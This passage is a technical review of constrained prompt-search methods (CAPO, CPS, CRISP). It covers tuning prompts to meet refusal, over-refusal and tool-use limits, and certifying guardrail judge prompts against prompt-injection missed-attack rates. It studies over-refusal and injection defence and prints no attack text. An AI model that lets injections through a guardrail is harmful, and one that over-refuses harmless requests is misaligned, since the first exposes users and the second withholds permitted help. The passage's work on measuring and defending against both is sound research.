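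Smaller steps don't solve the problem at 0.85, but they can hide it. With a step size of 1, the multiplier is still at 0.634 after six updates, so a search that ends there returns B. Two updates later the multiplier drops to 0.534 and C takes the lead, and the search then keeps switching between B and C. Averaging the residuals of the top two prompts has a similar effect. With a step size of 4, averaging keeps the multiplier between about 0.45 and 0.65 after the first few rounds, but the top prompt still switches between B and C.

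The example leaves out rewriting, which is the main purpose of CAPO. In a real search, the multiplier also indicates which failure the rewriter should work on, and rewriting may produce a prompt that meets the threshold and does the task better than B. Some change in the multiplier may help the search, because it puts prompts from both sides of the threshold near the top of the ranking. But the published algorithm also uses this changing multiplier to pick the final prompt, where the changes only make the choice less reliable.

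### When the threshold is out of reach

None of the six prompts meets a minimum refusal rate of 0.95. With that minimum, prompt A leads with a residual of 0.017. The multiplier rises by about 0.07 per round and reaches 1.4 after six rounds, and the algorithm returns A. This is a reasonable fallback as long as the developer knows that A fails the requirement.

If the pool also contained the prompt that refuses everything, that prompt would overtake A only once the multiplier reached about 9, which would take more than 100 rounds. In a pool of less safe prompts, it would take the lead much sooner. If F were the only other prompt, its residual of 0.51 would raise the multiplier from 1 to 3.04 in one round. The prompt that refuses everything beats F at any multiplier above about 1.27, so it would lead from the second round on. A search that adapts its weights therefore needs a limit on over-refusal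 as much as a search with a fixed weight does.

### The duality gap

The six-prompt search keeps switching at a threshold of 0.85 because the pool has a duality gap. For a given multiplier, the highest Lagrangian score in the pool is an upper bound on the best feasible task score, because a feasible prompt's Lagrangian score is its task score plus a bonus for any surplus refusals. The bound is 0.693 at a multiplier of 1, 0.672 at 0.360, and 0.710 at 0.

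The multiplier update is meant to minimize this bound. The minimum is about 0.667, at a multiplier of 0.548, where B and C tie. The best feasible prompt, B, has a task score of 0.640, and the difference of 0.027 is the duality gap. Adding U to the pool would raise the best feasible task score to 0.655 and reduce the gap to 0.012.

The bound of 0.667 is the task score of a mixture that sends about 32% of requests to B and 68% to C, which gives an average refusal score of 0.85. The gap is the task score lost by using a single prompt instead of this mixture.

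CAPO's cycle comes close to such a mixture. B and D have an average refusal score of exactly 0.850 and an average task score of 0.665, just below the bound. The update therefore reaches its target on average, but the developer needs a single prompt, and neither B nor D has the average scores. If CAPO returned the prompt from one of the six rounds, chosen at random, as Du and colleagues do with their models, the expected refusal score would be about 0.88, but there would be a one-in-three chance of getting C or D, which both fall below the threshold.

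The same problem exists in training. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that standard updates guarantee only that the average over all rounds converges, while developers deploy the model from the last round. A simple case of their example is a game in which one player picks x to make the product xy as large as possible and the other picks y to make it as small as possible. The solution is x = y = 0. But if both players adjust their numbers simultaneously in small steps, they circle the solution and drift away from it. Their remedy adds a prediction of the next step to each update, which damps the circling.

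Damping would help much less in the six-prompt pool. It could hold the multiplier near 0.548, but B and C tie there, so a tiny change in the multiplier or in one measurement decides which prompt wins. C has a refusal score of 0.827 and isn't feasible. The method of Li, Ju and Shroff can do better because a trained model's answer probabilities can shift gradually from one kind of answer to another. A prompt search has no prompt halfway between B and C unless the rewriter writes one.

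### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Dong and colleagues support CAPO with a mathematical analysis that assumes strong duality, meaning that there is no duality gap. The analysis also assumes that a saddle point exists. A saddle point is a pair of a prompt and a multiplier where the prompt has the highest Lagrangian score under that multiplier, and the prompt's residual leaves the multiplier unchanged after an update. At a saddle point, either the prompt meets the threshold exactly or the multiplier is zero.

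At a refusal threshold of 0.80, prompt D and a multiplier of 0.360 form a saddle point. No saddle point exists at a threshold of 0.85. Prompt B exceeds that threshold, so it could form a saddle point only with a multiplier of zero, but at zero the top prompt is F. Prompt U meets the threshold exactly, but no multiplier makes it the top prompt.

The analysis avoids this difficulty by imagining a map that assigns each prompt to a point in a continuous space, and working with those points instead. It assumes that, for every multiplier, the Lagrangian score is strongly concave over the space, meaning it has a single peak and falls away from it at least as fast as a parabola. It also assumes that a rewrite moves uphill on average. The guarantee applies to the average of the points the search visits. Even if these assumptions hold, that average need not correspond to any text, just as the average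 of B and D in the example is not a prompt.

Dong and colleagues tested whether rewrites raise the score, and on average they did. But they tested the trained rewriter from DCAPO, not the fixed one that CAPO uses. The test supports the assumption about rewrites, but it doesn't show whether the scores have a single peak.

For T rounds with a constant step size β, the analysis gives

gap ≤ D² / (2βT) + βG² / 2 + average search error.

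The gap here combines lost task score with violations, weighted by up to the multiplier cap. D is the width of the range allowed for the multiplier (10 with one requirement), and G is an upper bound on the size of the residuals. The average search error is how far, on average, the prompts found fall short of the best possible Lagrangian scores.

With the default settings, the first term is 100/48, or about 2.1. Violations count up to tenfold, so this term alone would allow a refusal score 20 percentage points below the threshold. The second term doesn't shrink with more rounds unless the step size shrinks too. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet the conditions for full convergence, which include shrinking steps. The analysis is a reason to try the method, but it gives no useful guarantee for a search of six rounds.

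Researchers who train models with these updates have raised similar doubts. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains a language model to turn questions into database queries under several limits, notes that the thresholded problem and its multiplier version are equivalent only in special cases, such as convex problems, and that training a language model is generally not such a case. Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024) report in *L3Ms* that, in their experience, learned multipliers were extremely sensitive to the learning rate. They instead used a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows as a score approaches its threshold, and gradually sharpened it during training. In the six-prompt pool, a sharp enough barrier at 0.85 would select B, as a minimum refusal rate does.

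### Feasibility gating and the final choice

CAPO's published algorithm doesn't check whether the prompt it returns is feasible. Later in the paper, however, Dong and colleagues describe an experiment that adds noise to the cost estimates used for "feasibility gating" and for the multiplier update. They don't define "feasibility gating", and neither the algorithm nor the list of settings includes such a step.

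The best clue is the caption of a graph of searches with different limits on tool use. According to the caption, the search returns the prompt with the highest Lagrangian score when no evaluated prompt meets a threshold, which implies that it does something else when one does. Most likely, the code has a final filter, missing from the published algorithm, that returns a feasible prompt whenever there is one. Gating could also mean that infeasible prompts can't become parents or can't survive a round, which would make CAPO a quite different search. The published description doesn't specify which of these is correct.

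If CAPO applied the minimum refusal rate of 0.85 as a final filter, it would return B in the example whether the search stopped after five rounds or six. The multiplier would still affect the rewriting and determine which prompts survive, but it would no longer determine which prompt the developer gets.

The filter should rank feasible prompts by task score rather than Lagrangian score, which would still reward refusals beyond the threshold. With U in the pool and a multiplier of 0.360, the Lagrangian score ranks B (0.658) ahead of U (0.655), even though U also meets the threshold and has a higher task score.

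The search should apply the filter to every prompt it has evaluated, including those it has discarded. U never leads the ranking, and at a multiplier of 0.560 it comes last of the six prompts that CAPO keeps, so one new prompt with a better Lagrangian score would push it out of the pool. Filtering the discarded prompts requires no further model calls, because CAPO has already measured their scores. The caption refers to evaluated prompts, which suggests that the code may filter all of them.

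The filter is only as accurate as the refusal scores it uses. B's score is 0.05 above the threshold, or about two standard errors on a test of 150 requests, so B would probably pass again on new requests. U's score is exactly at the threshold, so U has only about an even chance of passing again. A developer who needs more certainty can set the filter slightly above the required minimum, or retest the leading feasible prompts on requests the search has not used.

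## CAPO's experiments: fixed, Pareto and adaptive selection

Dong and colleagues compared CAPO with three earlier prompt searches that don't adapt their weights. Two used a fixed weighted penalty, and the third used Pareto ranking, which prefers prompts that no other prompt dominates. CAPO met every limit in all six main settings, while each of the others did so in at most one. This result favours adaptive weights, but many passes and failures were very narrow, and the fixed weights were not tuned.

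### Three customer-service domains

The main experiments use τ²-bench, a test in which a language model acts as a customer-service agent for an airline, a retailer or a telecom company. The agent calls software tools to look up and change records, and a second model plays the customer. The task score is the share of requests that the agent completes correctly. Dong and colleagues tested two task models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, in each domain.

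The limits in these settings apply to human transfers, extra tool calls and prompt length, not to refusals. Transfers to a human agent are counted per 100 conversations, extra tool calls are measured as a percentage of the calls in a reference solution, and the prompt can be at most 5,000 characters long.

Dong and colleagues set the transfer and tool-use limits separately for each domain and model, relative to the starting prompt's scores on the training tasks. For Airline with GPT-5-mini, the limits are 35 transfers and 105% extra tool calls. The starting prompt also scores 35.0 and 105.0 on the test tasks, so either the training and test scores happened to match or the test tasks influenced the limits.

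The two searches with fixed weights, APO and GEPA, ranked prompts by task score minus each cost, with every weight set to 1. APO rewrites prompts using written criticism of their errors. The third search, MOPO, used NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm that sorts the pool into layers. The first layer holds the Pareto-optimal prompts, and each later layer holds the prompts that are Pareto-optimal once the earlier layers are removed. Within a layer, NSGA-II prefers prompts whose scores are far from their neighbours' scores.

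MOPO's ranking does not use the limits. In the six-prompt Orthography pool, NSGA-II would put A, B, C, D and F in the first layer and favour A and F because their scores are the most extreme. F would therefore rank near the top despite its low refusal score.

### Results in six settings

Each cell gives the task score of the final prompt and any limits it broke. The test had 20 tasks for Airline and 40 for each of the other domains.

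| Setting | Starting prompt | APO | GEPA | MOPO | CAPO(EA) | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5-mini | 0.250, none | 0.250, tools | 0.300, none | 0.450, tools | 0.500, none | 0.450, none |
| Airline, GPT-5.1 | 0.550, transfers and tools | 0.450, tools | 0.650, tools | 0.600, tools and length | 0.500, tools | 0.450, none |
| Retail, GPT-5-mini | 0.500, tools | 0.575, tools | 0.500, tools | 0.550, tools and length | 0.500, none | 0.550, none |
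| Retail, GPT-5.1 | 0.625, tools | 0.625, tools | 0.450, tools | 0.750, tools and length | 0.675, none | 0.625, none |
| Telecom, GPT-5-mini | 0.400, transfers and tools | 0.375, none | 0.325, transfers and tools | 0.450, length | 0.475, transfers | 0.500, none |
| Telecom, GPT-5.1 | 0.600, tools | 0.550, transfers | 0.525, all three | 0.675, length | 0.675, length | 0.750, none |

CAPO(EA) uses the same adaptive multipliers as CAPO but picks parents differently, and it met all the limits in only three settings. The multipliers alone therefore don't explain CAPO's perfect record.

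According to the paper's text, the best feasible CAPO prompt has a higher task score than the starting prompt in five settings and the same score in the sixth. The table contradicts this for Airline with GPT-5.1, where the only feasible prompt scores 0.450 and the starting prompt 0.550, a loss of two tasks out of 20. The starting prompt broke two limits, so the loss may simply result from meeting them.

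Some of the results depend on a single tool call. The tool-use scores are consistent with totals of 61 reference calls for Airline and 186 for Retail. If those totals are right, CAPO's agent made 64 extra calls on Airline with GPT-5-mini, and one more would have broken the limit. On Retail with GPT-5.1, the starting prompt led to 94 extra calls, one over the limit. APO returned a prompt with identical scores and length, presumably the starting prompt, so it also failed by one call. Some results were similarly close on prompt length. MOPO's only failure on Telecom with GPT-5-mini was a prompt of 5,016 characters, while CAPO's Airline prompt passed with 4,984.

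The results would probably change if Dong and colleagues repeated the test. In each of the three GPT-5-mini domains, CAPO met at least one limit by less than the reported standard error. The paper also appears to understate these standard errors. A task score of 0.50 on 40 tasks has a standard error of about 0.08, but the paper gives 0.041 for CAPO on Telecom. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, the usual error bars are too small even when calculated correctly.

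The paper also seems to include accidental repeat tests of one prompt. On Telecom with GPT-5-mini, GEPA returned a prompt with exactly as many characters as the starting prompt. One CAPO run with a different step size also returned a prompt of that length, to the precision given. If all three are the same prompt, it led to 310%, 404% and 211% extra tool calls. The limit was 250%, so the same prompt would have failed the requirement twice and passed it once.

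Still, noise is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. CAPO also met every limit in three domains with Ministral-8B, a smaller open model, and in a chatbot study, a privacy study and a small coding study. In total, it met every limit in all 12 settings, compared with three of 11 for APO, one of 11 for GEPA and none of 12 for MOPO. In the privacy study, which had only one limit, APO met it with a task score of 0.771, close to 0.782 for CAPO and 0.789 for CAPO(EA).

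### Refusals in the chatbot study

The chatbot study is the most relevant part of the paper for a safety rule, because it measures both refusals of harmful requests and over-refusal. The task is to solve grade-school maths problems within four limits. At most 15% of answers may be too long, and the model may fail to refuse at most 5% of harmful requests, miscount letters in at most 10% of counting questions, and refuse at most 12% of harmless requests. The harmful requests come from the public AdvBench set. The harmless ones share words with harmful requests, as in a question about how to kill a process on a Linux computer.

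The paper's percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 128, so the table gives counts. The last column subtracts the four failure counts from the number of correct answers, which gives the same ranking as a weighted penalty with every weight set to 1.

| Prompt | Correct answers | Too long | Harmful requests not refused | Counting errors | Harmless requests refused | Equal-weight total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
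| Most allowed | – | 19 | 6 | 12 | 15 | – |
| Starting prompt | 119 | 100 | 1 | 4 | 22 | −8 |
| APO | 113 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 90 |
| GEPA | 118 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 20 | 83 |
| MOPO | 114 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 17 | 90 |
| CAPO(EA) | 118 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 89 |
| CAPO | 115 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 102 |

Every prompt met the limit on failures to refuse, including the starting prompt, which had a refusal score of 0.992. The experiment therefore tests whether a search can shorten answers and reduce over-refusal without losing refusals the model already gives, not whether adaptive weights can make an unsafe prompt safe enough.

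The three earlier searches all solved the length problem but failed on over-refusal. APO missed the over-refusal limit by one response, MOPO by two and GEPA by five. CAPO met it with five responses to spare, a clearer success than most of its customer-service results. CAPO(EA) met it with two to spare, but met the letter-counting limit exactly.

CAPO's prompt also has the highest equal-weight total by a wide margin. If APO or GEPA had found this prompt and measured the same scores, fixed weights of 1 would have selected it. The final choice didn't need adaptive weights, so CAPO's advantage here must come from the prompts its search generated and kept. The multipliers may have helped by focusing the rewriter on reducing over-refusal, but the comparison can't isolate their effect because the rest of the search also differs.

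The choice between the two CAPO prompts depends on the selection rule. Under the four limits, CAPO(EA)'s prompt has the most correct answers of any feasible prompt, 118. Safety-first ordering picks CAPO's prompt, because the model refused all 128 harmful requests with it. With CAPO(EA)'s prompt, the model gave three more correct answers but failed to refuse four harmful requests, which the 5% limit permits.

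Without the limit on over-refusal, GEPA's prompt would also be feasible and would tie with CAPO(EA)'s on correct answers. The model refused 20 of the 128 harmless requests under GEPA's prompt, barely fewer than the 22 under the starting prompt. GEPA's prompt contains a long list of forbidden topics and an instruction to answer "refuse" to counting questions about unsafe content, which may explain why over-refusal fell so little.

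CAPO's prompt takes nearly the opposite approach. It forbids directly usable instructions for real-world harm, but tells the model to answer requests for them with safe, lawful or hypothetical alternatives instead of generic refusals. Its perfect refusal score is therefore surprising. The test may count a safe redirection as a refusal, or the model may have declined the AdvBench requests anyway. The paper doesn't describe the labelling in enough detail to tell which.

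Another chatbot run provides some evidence about a refusal limit that is hard to meet. The search began with 5% limits on both letter-counting errors and failures to refuse, and Dong and colleagues added the length limit after six rounds. The multiplier for refusals kept rising as the failure rate fell, while the one for letter counting stayed near zero. The length multiplier started at zero when its limit was added, then rose until no answers were too long. The method should behave this way, but the paper has no matching run with fixed weights.

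### Sensitivity to the step size, noise and limits

CAPO replaces several weights with one step size, which also needs tuning. Dong and colleagues tried four values on Airline and Telecom with GPT-5-mini:

| Step size | Airline task score | Airline limits | Telecom task score | Telecom limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | Too many tool calls | 0.375 | Too many transfers |
| 2 | 0.400 | Too many tool calls | 0.425 | Too many transfers |
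| 4 | 0.450 | Met | 0.500 | Met |
| 8 | 0.400 | Too many tool calls | 0.475 | Met |

Only a step size of 4 met every limit in both domains. The sweep's results for this step size match the test results in the main comparison, and Dong and colleagues cite the sweep as their reason for making 4 the default. They therefore chose CAPO's setting after seeing its results on these test tasks, but left the weights of APO and GEPA at 1. With a step size of 2, CAPO would have broken at least one limit in each domain.

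The three failed Airline runs have identical scores on all four measures. They may have returned the same prompt, perhaps one written in the first round, when every run still had multipliers of 1. If so, the Airline sweep contains only two different results and shows little about how performance varies with the step size.

Other versions of the multiplier update are designed to oscillate less. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, also use the current size of the violation and how quickly it is changing, and they separately correct for rewards and costs on different scales. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalizes this to a controller that also estimates outside disturbances. CAPO uses the plain update, and Dong and colleagues didn't test either refinement.

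In the experiment with noisy cost estimates, the scores used to rank the prompts stayed exact. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 made the final prompt infeasible on Airline and Telecom but not on Retail, and a standard deviation of 2.0 made it infeasible on all three.

Dong and colleagues call the smaller amount of noise "mild", but it is much larger than the sampling error in most of their measurements. With a step size of 4, noise of 0.5 typically moves a multiplier by 2 in one round. Noise of 2.0 moves it by 8, nearly the whole range from 0 to 10. The experiment shows that CAPO needs usable cost estimates, but not how it performs with ordinary measurement error. It also can't show which part failed, because the same noise affected both the gate and the multipliers.

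Changing the limit on extra tool calls had a less predictable effect. On Airline with GPT-5-mini, the final multiplier rose from 1.0 at a limit of 200% to 2.5 at 100% and to its cap of 10 at 50%. With the penalty this heavy, the search found no feasible prompt. The prompt it returned led to 92% extra calls, more than the 80% achieved under the 100% limit. Transfers also rose to 95 per 100 conversations, above the usual limit of 35.

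The 100% limit also produced a better prompt than the main experiment's looser 105% limit, with a task score of 0.500 instead of 0.450 and fewer extra tool calls. Every prompt that meets the 100% limit also meets the 105% limit, so a perfect search couldn't do better under the stricter one. Chance differences between runs can evidently matter more than a small change in the limit, and the main comparison appears to use only one run per method in each setting.

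### The ablations

CAPO's ablations remove or replace parts of the method to see what each contributes. On Airline with GPT-5-mini, one version wrote 4, 8 or 16 candidate prompts in a single batch, without rounds of feedback. The best of 16 scored 0.500 on the task, higher than CAPO's 0.450, but led to 128% extra tool calls. Another version told the rewriter the limits without adjusting any weights. This was not enough to enforce them, as the resulting prompt led to 207% extra calls.

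EvoPrompt-GA, an evolutionary search with every weight fixed at 1, is the closest of these methods to a test of fixed weights. On Airline, it matched CAPO's task score but led to 120% extra tool calls, about nine too many over 20 tasks. On Retail, its task score was much higher than CAPO's, 0.675 against 0.550, but its tool-use figure was 62%, above the 50% limit. EvoPrompt-GA also combines pairs of prompts, while CAPO rewrites single prompts, so the difference in results has at least two possible causes.

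A "count-based" version of CAPO is more interesting to compare with hard rejection. Dong and colleagues never define it, but they contrast "binary" variants with multipliers that depend on the size of a violation. This version probably registers whether a limit is broken, or how often, but not by how much.

A search can count violations without rejecting infeasible prompts. It could let a high task score make up for the violations, or use the count only to raise a multiplier. The count would amount to hard rejection only if one violation always outweighed any possible gain in task score, and nothing in the paper suggests this.

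The count-based version met all the standard limits in both domains Dong and colleagues report, but its task scores were lower than CAPO's, at 0.225 versus 0.500 on Telecom and 0.425 versus 0.550 on Retail. This supports using the size of a violation, since a count doesn't distinguish a near miss from a large failure and so gives the search less information about which prompts to develop.

Dong and colleagues also claim that binary variants can't stay feasible under tighter limits. As evidence, they lowered the tool-use limit for the finished Telecom prompts from 250% to 70%. CAPO's prompt still passed with 34%, and the count-based one failed with 209%. But neither search had been run with the 70% limit, so the test shows only that CAPO's prompt was further below the original one. APO's Telecom prompt from the main comparison, which led to fewer calls than the reference solution, would also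 have passed.

### What a tuned fixed weight might achieve

The equal weights in the main comparison are an odd baseline because the penalties are on very different scales. The length penalty is the number of characters divided by 4,000, minus 1, so at a weight of 1 every extra 1,000 characters cancels a gain of 0.25 in task score. Lengthening a prompt from 300 to 4,700 characters adds 1.1 to the penalty, more than a perfect task score could offset. CAPO starts with the same weight on length, but if the top prompt in the first round has fewer than 4,000 characters, one update lowers the weight to zero.

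The baselines may not have used this formula as written. In all six settings, GEPA's final prompt has a lower equal-weight total on the test tasks than the starting prompt. A search using that total would be unlikely to select such prompts unless its own measurements were very different. Without the length term, GEPA's prompt would score higher than the starting prompt in three of the settings, so the code may treat length differently.

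A rough test on the published prompts suggests that two values of a single weight would have been enough to select the feasible prompt with the highest task score in every setting. Suppose a developer pools the six prompts for each setting, including the starting prompt and both CAPO prompts, and ranks them by task score minus a weighted penalty for extra tool calls, with no penalty for transfers or length. A weight of 1 selects the best feasible prompt in all four Airline and Retail settings, and a weight of 0 does so in both Telecom settings.

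But no single set of weights works in every domain. With GPT-5-mini, a feasible Retail prompt ranks first only if the weight on tool use is above 0.19. On Telecom, that weight has to be below 0.03, because CAPO(EA)'s infeasible prompt leads to far fewer tool calls than CAPO's. Adding weights on transfers or length doesn't reconcile these two requirements. This supports Dong and colleagues' argument that weights need to change between domains, though a developer could also tune a fixed weight for each.

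These calculations use the test results and include the prompts CAPO found. Like the re-ranking of SoS's prompts, they therefore can't show what a search with other weights would produce. To find out, Dong and colleagues would have needed to run APO and GEPA with several sets of weights, choose the best set on the search tasks and test it once.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to choose such a baseline. It tries eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks, excludes values that clearly reduce the reward or exceed an upper bound, and picks the remaining value with the fewest violations. The chosen multiplier is 0.3 in one environment and 1 in another. The same approach would take eight prompt searches with one refusal limit, but 512 with three limits if every combination were tried, which is a good practical reason to adapt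 the weights instead.

The only comparison in the paper with more than one fixed weighting involves training the task model itself. With Qwen3-32B, both a loose and a strict set of penalties met every limit in all three domains, but the strict set had task scores of only 0, 0.125 and 0.025, compared with 0.150, 0.300 and 0.175 for the loose set. DCAPO, which trains the prompt rewriter and adapts its multipliers, did better than both in every domain. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, each fixed set met the limits in just one domain, and on Airline the stricter penalties tripled the number of transfers. The effect of fixed weights thus depends heavily on the model. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of adaptive weights from that of changing the prompt instead of the model.

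The experiments also lack a simpler baseline, in which APO, GEPA and MOPO return the best feasible prompt among those they evaluated. CAPO may already use such a filter. On Airline with GPT-5-mini, the starting prompt met every limit on the test tasks, but APO and MOPO both returned prompts that broke the tool-use limit, and APO's prompt didn't improve the task score. If the starting prompt also met the limits on the search tasks, a final filter would have given both methods a feasible result in this setting without changing their weights.

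The searches also evaluated different numbers of prompts. MOPO writes several new versions of each prompt in its pool, while CAPO and GEPA rewrite only selected parents. Dong and colleagues give formulas for how the computation per round grows, but not the total number of prompts each search tested, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the selection rule and how much from the number of prompts tested.

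## CPS and CRISP: rejecting prompts above a missed-attack limit

A developer with a firm safety limit can drop the weight and reject every prompt that exceeds the limit. Jawad and colleagues applied this approach to guardrails in November 2026, using a statistical test to decide which prompts qualify. Their missed-attack rate corresponds to 1 − S, so a 10% limit on missed attacks means a minimum refusal rate of 0.90. The benign pass rate, the share of harmless inputs let through, replaces the task score.

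The guardrail is a general-purpose language model, called the judge, prompted to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. Many hosted models return only this answer, not the probabilities behind it, so a developer using one can make the guardrail stricter only by changing the prompt, not by moving a numerical cutoff.

Jawad and colleagues propose two procedures. Certified Prompt Search (CPS) generates a fixed pool of prompts, then tests them against the missed-attack limit. Constrained Risk-calibrated Iterative System-prompt Optimization (CRISP) uses the test results to generate more prompts.

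### How CPS certifies a prompt

CPS splits the labelled examples into 20% for writing prompts, 60% for certifying them and 20% for a final test. It draws 20 random samples from the first part and runs GEPA on each, which gives 20 candidate prompts. On Deepset, the smaller of the paper's two prompt-injection datasets, each sample has only about 26 examples.

CPS then runs all 20 prompts on the certification examples and counts the attacks each one misses. It uses each count to calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest missed-attack rate still plausible given the result. It rejects every prompt whose bound is above the limit and returns the remaining prompt with the highest benign pass rate.

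If the limit is 10%, a prompt whose true missed-attack rate is 10% still has a 0.9^m chance of catching all of m malicious examples. With one candidate and a 10% allowed chance of wrongly certifying it, 0.9^m must be at most 0.10, which takes 22 examples. With 20 candidates, the chance that some unsafe prompt passes by luck is higher, so CPS divides the allowance equally, giving each candidate 0.10/20, or 0.005. Since 0.9^50 is 0.0052 and 0.9^51 is 0.0046, a prompt that misses no attacks needs 51 malicious examples to be certified.

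By the same calculation, a prompt from a pool of 100 candidates would need 66 examples without a miss, so enlarging the pool adds few examples. Lowering the limit to 5% adds more, since even a prompt from a pool of 20 would then need 104.

A prompt that misses some attacks needs even more data to pass. Deepset has 149 malicious certification examples, and at a 10% limit a prompt can miss at most 5 of them (3.4%). BIPIA has 903, and a prompt can miss about 67 (7.4%). The same limit is therefore much stricter in practice on the smaller dataset.

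With at least 90% probability, every prompt CPS certifies has a true missed-attack rate within the limit. This assumes that the labels are right and that future inputs resemble the certification examples. If the mix of attacks changes, or the developer switches to another judge model, the certificate may no longer hold.

The paper also gives a much looser guarantee for the benign pass rate. At 90% confidence, the chosen prompt's true pass rate is within about 12 percentage points of the best certified prompt's on BIPIA, and within about 22 points on Deepset.

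### When every prompt fails

Jawad and colleagues tested CPS on prompt injection, an attack that tries to override a model's instructions. The 12 test settings combined two judge models, two datasets and missed-attack limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. CPS certified no prompt in four of these settings.

The cause seems to differ between settings. On Deepset with gpt-4o-mini as the judge, a shortage of data was at least part of the cause. The prompt CPS chose at the 20% limit missed only 5% of attacks on the final test. Because CPS uses the same pool at every limit, that prompt was also available at the 10% limit. It failed certification there, so it must have missed at least 6 of the 149 certification attacks. With more certification data, it might have passed.

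More data would probably have helped less on BIPIA with gpt-5.4-mini. With 903 malicious examples, a prompt could miss about 16% of them and still qualify at the 20% limit, but all 20 prompts missed more. GEPA had optimized them for accuracy, so the search didn't specifically favor prompts that missed fewer attacks.

In a case like this, rejecting prompts outright leaves the developer with no usable prompt and no indication of how to improve one. A prompt that misses 17% of attacks is rejected just like one that misses 60%, though the first may need only one more sentence to pass.

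Rejecting prompts during the search would be worse, because the starting prompt was already far above all three limits. It missed 60% of BIPIA attacks with gpt-4o-mini and 38% with gpt-5.4-mini. A search that immediately discarded every prompt over the limit would discard this one, its only prompt, before generating another.

Evolutionary computation, which improves solutions through repeated selection and variation, has the same difficulty. Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008) write in *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization* that researchers generally recognize that removing every infeasible solution works poorly. A very large penalty has nearly the same effect as removing them, while a very small one fills the population with infeasible solutions that score well on the objective. They know of no way to calculate the right penalty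 from first principles.

### Keeping two populations

Kimbrough and colleagues avoid choosing a penalty by keeping feasible and infeasible solutions in separate populations. The algorithm selects feasible parents only by their objective scores and infeasible parents only by how badly they violate the constraints. It then creates new solutions within each population by crossover and random mutation.

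The algorithm tests whether each new solution is feasible and puts it in the matching population. A child of two infeasible parents can therefore enter the feasible population, and vice versa. These children carry material between the two populations, which never interbreed directly.

This allows a search to start without any feasible solutions. Kimbrough and colleagues describe an earlier case in which the algorithm took more than 2,500 generations to find its first feasible solution. A search that rejected infeasible solutions outright would have had nothing to breed from until then.

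The infeasible population can also help after feasible solutions appear. The best solution to a constrained problem often lies at or near the boundary of the feasible region, where further gain would break a constraint. Selection for smaller violations moves infeasible solutions towards that boundary, and some of their children cross it. Because the algorithm ignores objective scores when it selects the parents, these children may differ from the solutions already in the feasible population. Kimbrough and colleagues tracked both populations and found that material from the infeasible one influenced the best solution and sometimes dominated it.

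The method is less useful if the best solution lies well inside the feasible region. The second population may then only slow the search, or even misdirect it if solutions near the boundary are almost as good as the best one. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that outright rejection might work better in that case.

### How CRISP rewrites prompts

CRISP applies the two-population idea to prompts, using a language model instead of mutation and crossover. It starts from one simple prompt and runs for up to 20 rounds. In each round it can write two new prompts, one from a certified parent and one from an uncertified parent.

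The certified parent is the prompt with the highest benign pass rate on the training examples. CRISP gives the rewriting model up to three harmless inputs that this prompt wrongly blocked and up to three attacks that it caught, with instructions to write a version that allows the harmless inputs and still blocks the attacks.

The uncertified parent is the prompt with the lowest missed-attack rate on the training examples, regardless of its pass rate. For this parent, the rewriting model receives examples of missed attacks and correctly allowed inputs, and has to write a prompt that blocks the attacks without blocking the allowed inputs. CRISP also gives the model the parent's current missed-attack rate and the limit, and instructs it to keep the prompt short to avoid overfitting to a few examples.

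In the six-prompt Orthography pool, only A and B would be feasible with a minimum refusal rate of 0.85. CRISP would rewrite B, which has the higher task score of the two, to improve its task performance. It would also rewrite C, which is infeasible because it is four refusals short of the minimum on 150 requests. A rewrite of C could meet the minimum and still do the task better than B. F has the best task score, but CRISP wouldn't rewrite it while a safer infeasible prompt was available, so its wording could go unused even if F stayed in the pool.

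Certification is harder for CRISP than for CPS because each new prompt depends on earlier certification results. If the search used exact scores on the certification examples after every rewrite, it could gradually fit the prompts to those examples, which would invalidate the confidence bounds. CRISP limits this overfitting with a reusable holdout, a procedure that reveals very little about the certification data.

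The procedure calculates a bound from the training examples and rejects the prompt if that bound is above the limit. Otherwise, it checks the prompt on the certification examples. If the check supports the training bound, CRISP receives only that result. If it doesn't, CRISP receives a rounded estimate, or stops when the data can't support another safe answer. Each check uses some of the 10% error allowance, so the test is stricter for later prompts.

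This is a drawback when data is scarce, as in Deepset, which has only 58 malicious training examples. Under the published formula with a 10% limit, the first prompt checked can miss at most one of them, and later prompts can't miss any. After four checks, even a prompt with no misses has a training bound above 10%, so CRISP can certify at most four prompts in this setting, however many rounds remain. A single failed check would also end the search.

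On BIPIA, with 301 malicious training examples, the test is less strict but still stricter than the one in CPS. At a 10% limit, the first prompt to reach a check can miss at most about 20 training attacks, or 6.6%, and by the fourth check the maximum falls to about 5%. CPS lets every candidate miss up to about 7.4% of the attacks in the certification set.

### From a strict prompt to a useful one

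Jawad and colleagues ran two longer searches on BIPIA with gpt-5.4-mini and recorded the prompt that CRISP would have returned at different points. Each cell gives the missed-attack rate and then the benign pass rate on the final test.

| Rounds | 20% limit | 30% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None certified | None certified |
| 1 | 0.01 / 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.06 / 0.66 | 0.10 / 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.15 / 0.82 | 0.17 / 0.80 |
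| 10 | 0.11 / 0.83 | 0.24 / 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.11 / 0.83 | 0.24 / 0.84 |
| 40 | 0.11 / 0.83 | 0.16 / 0.84 |

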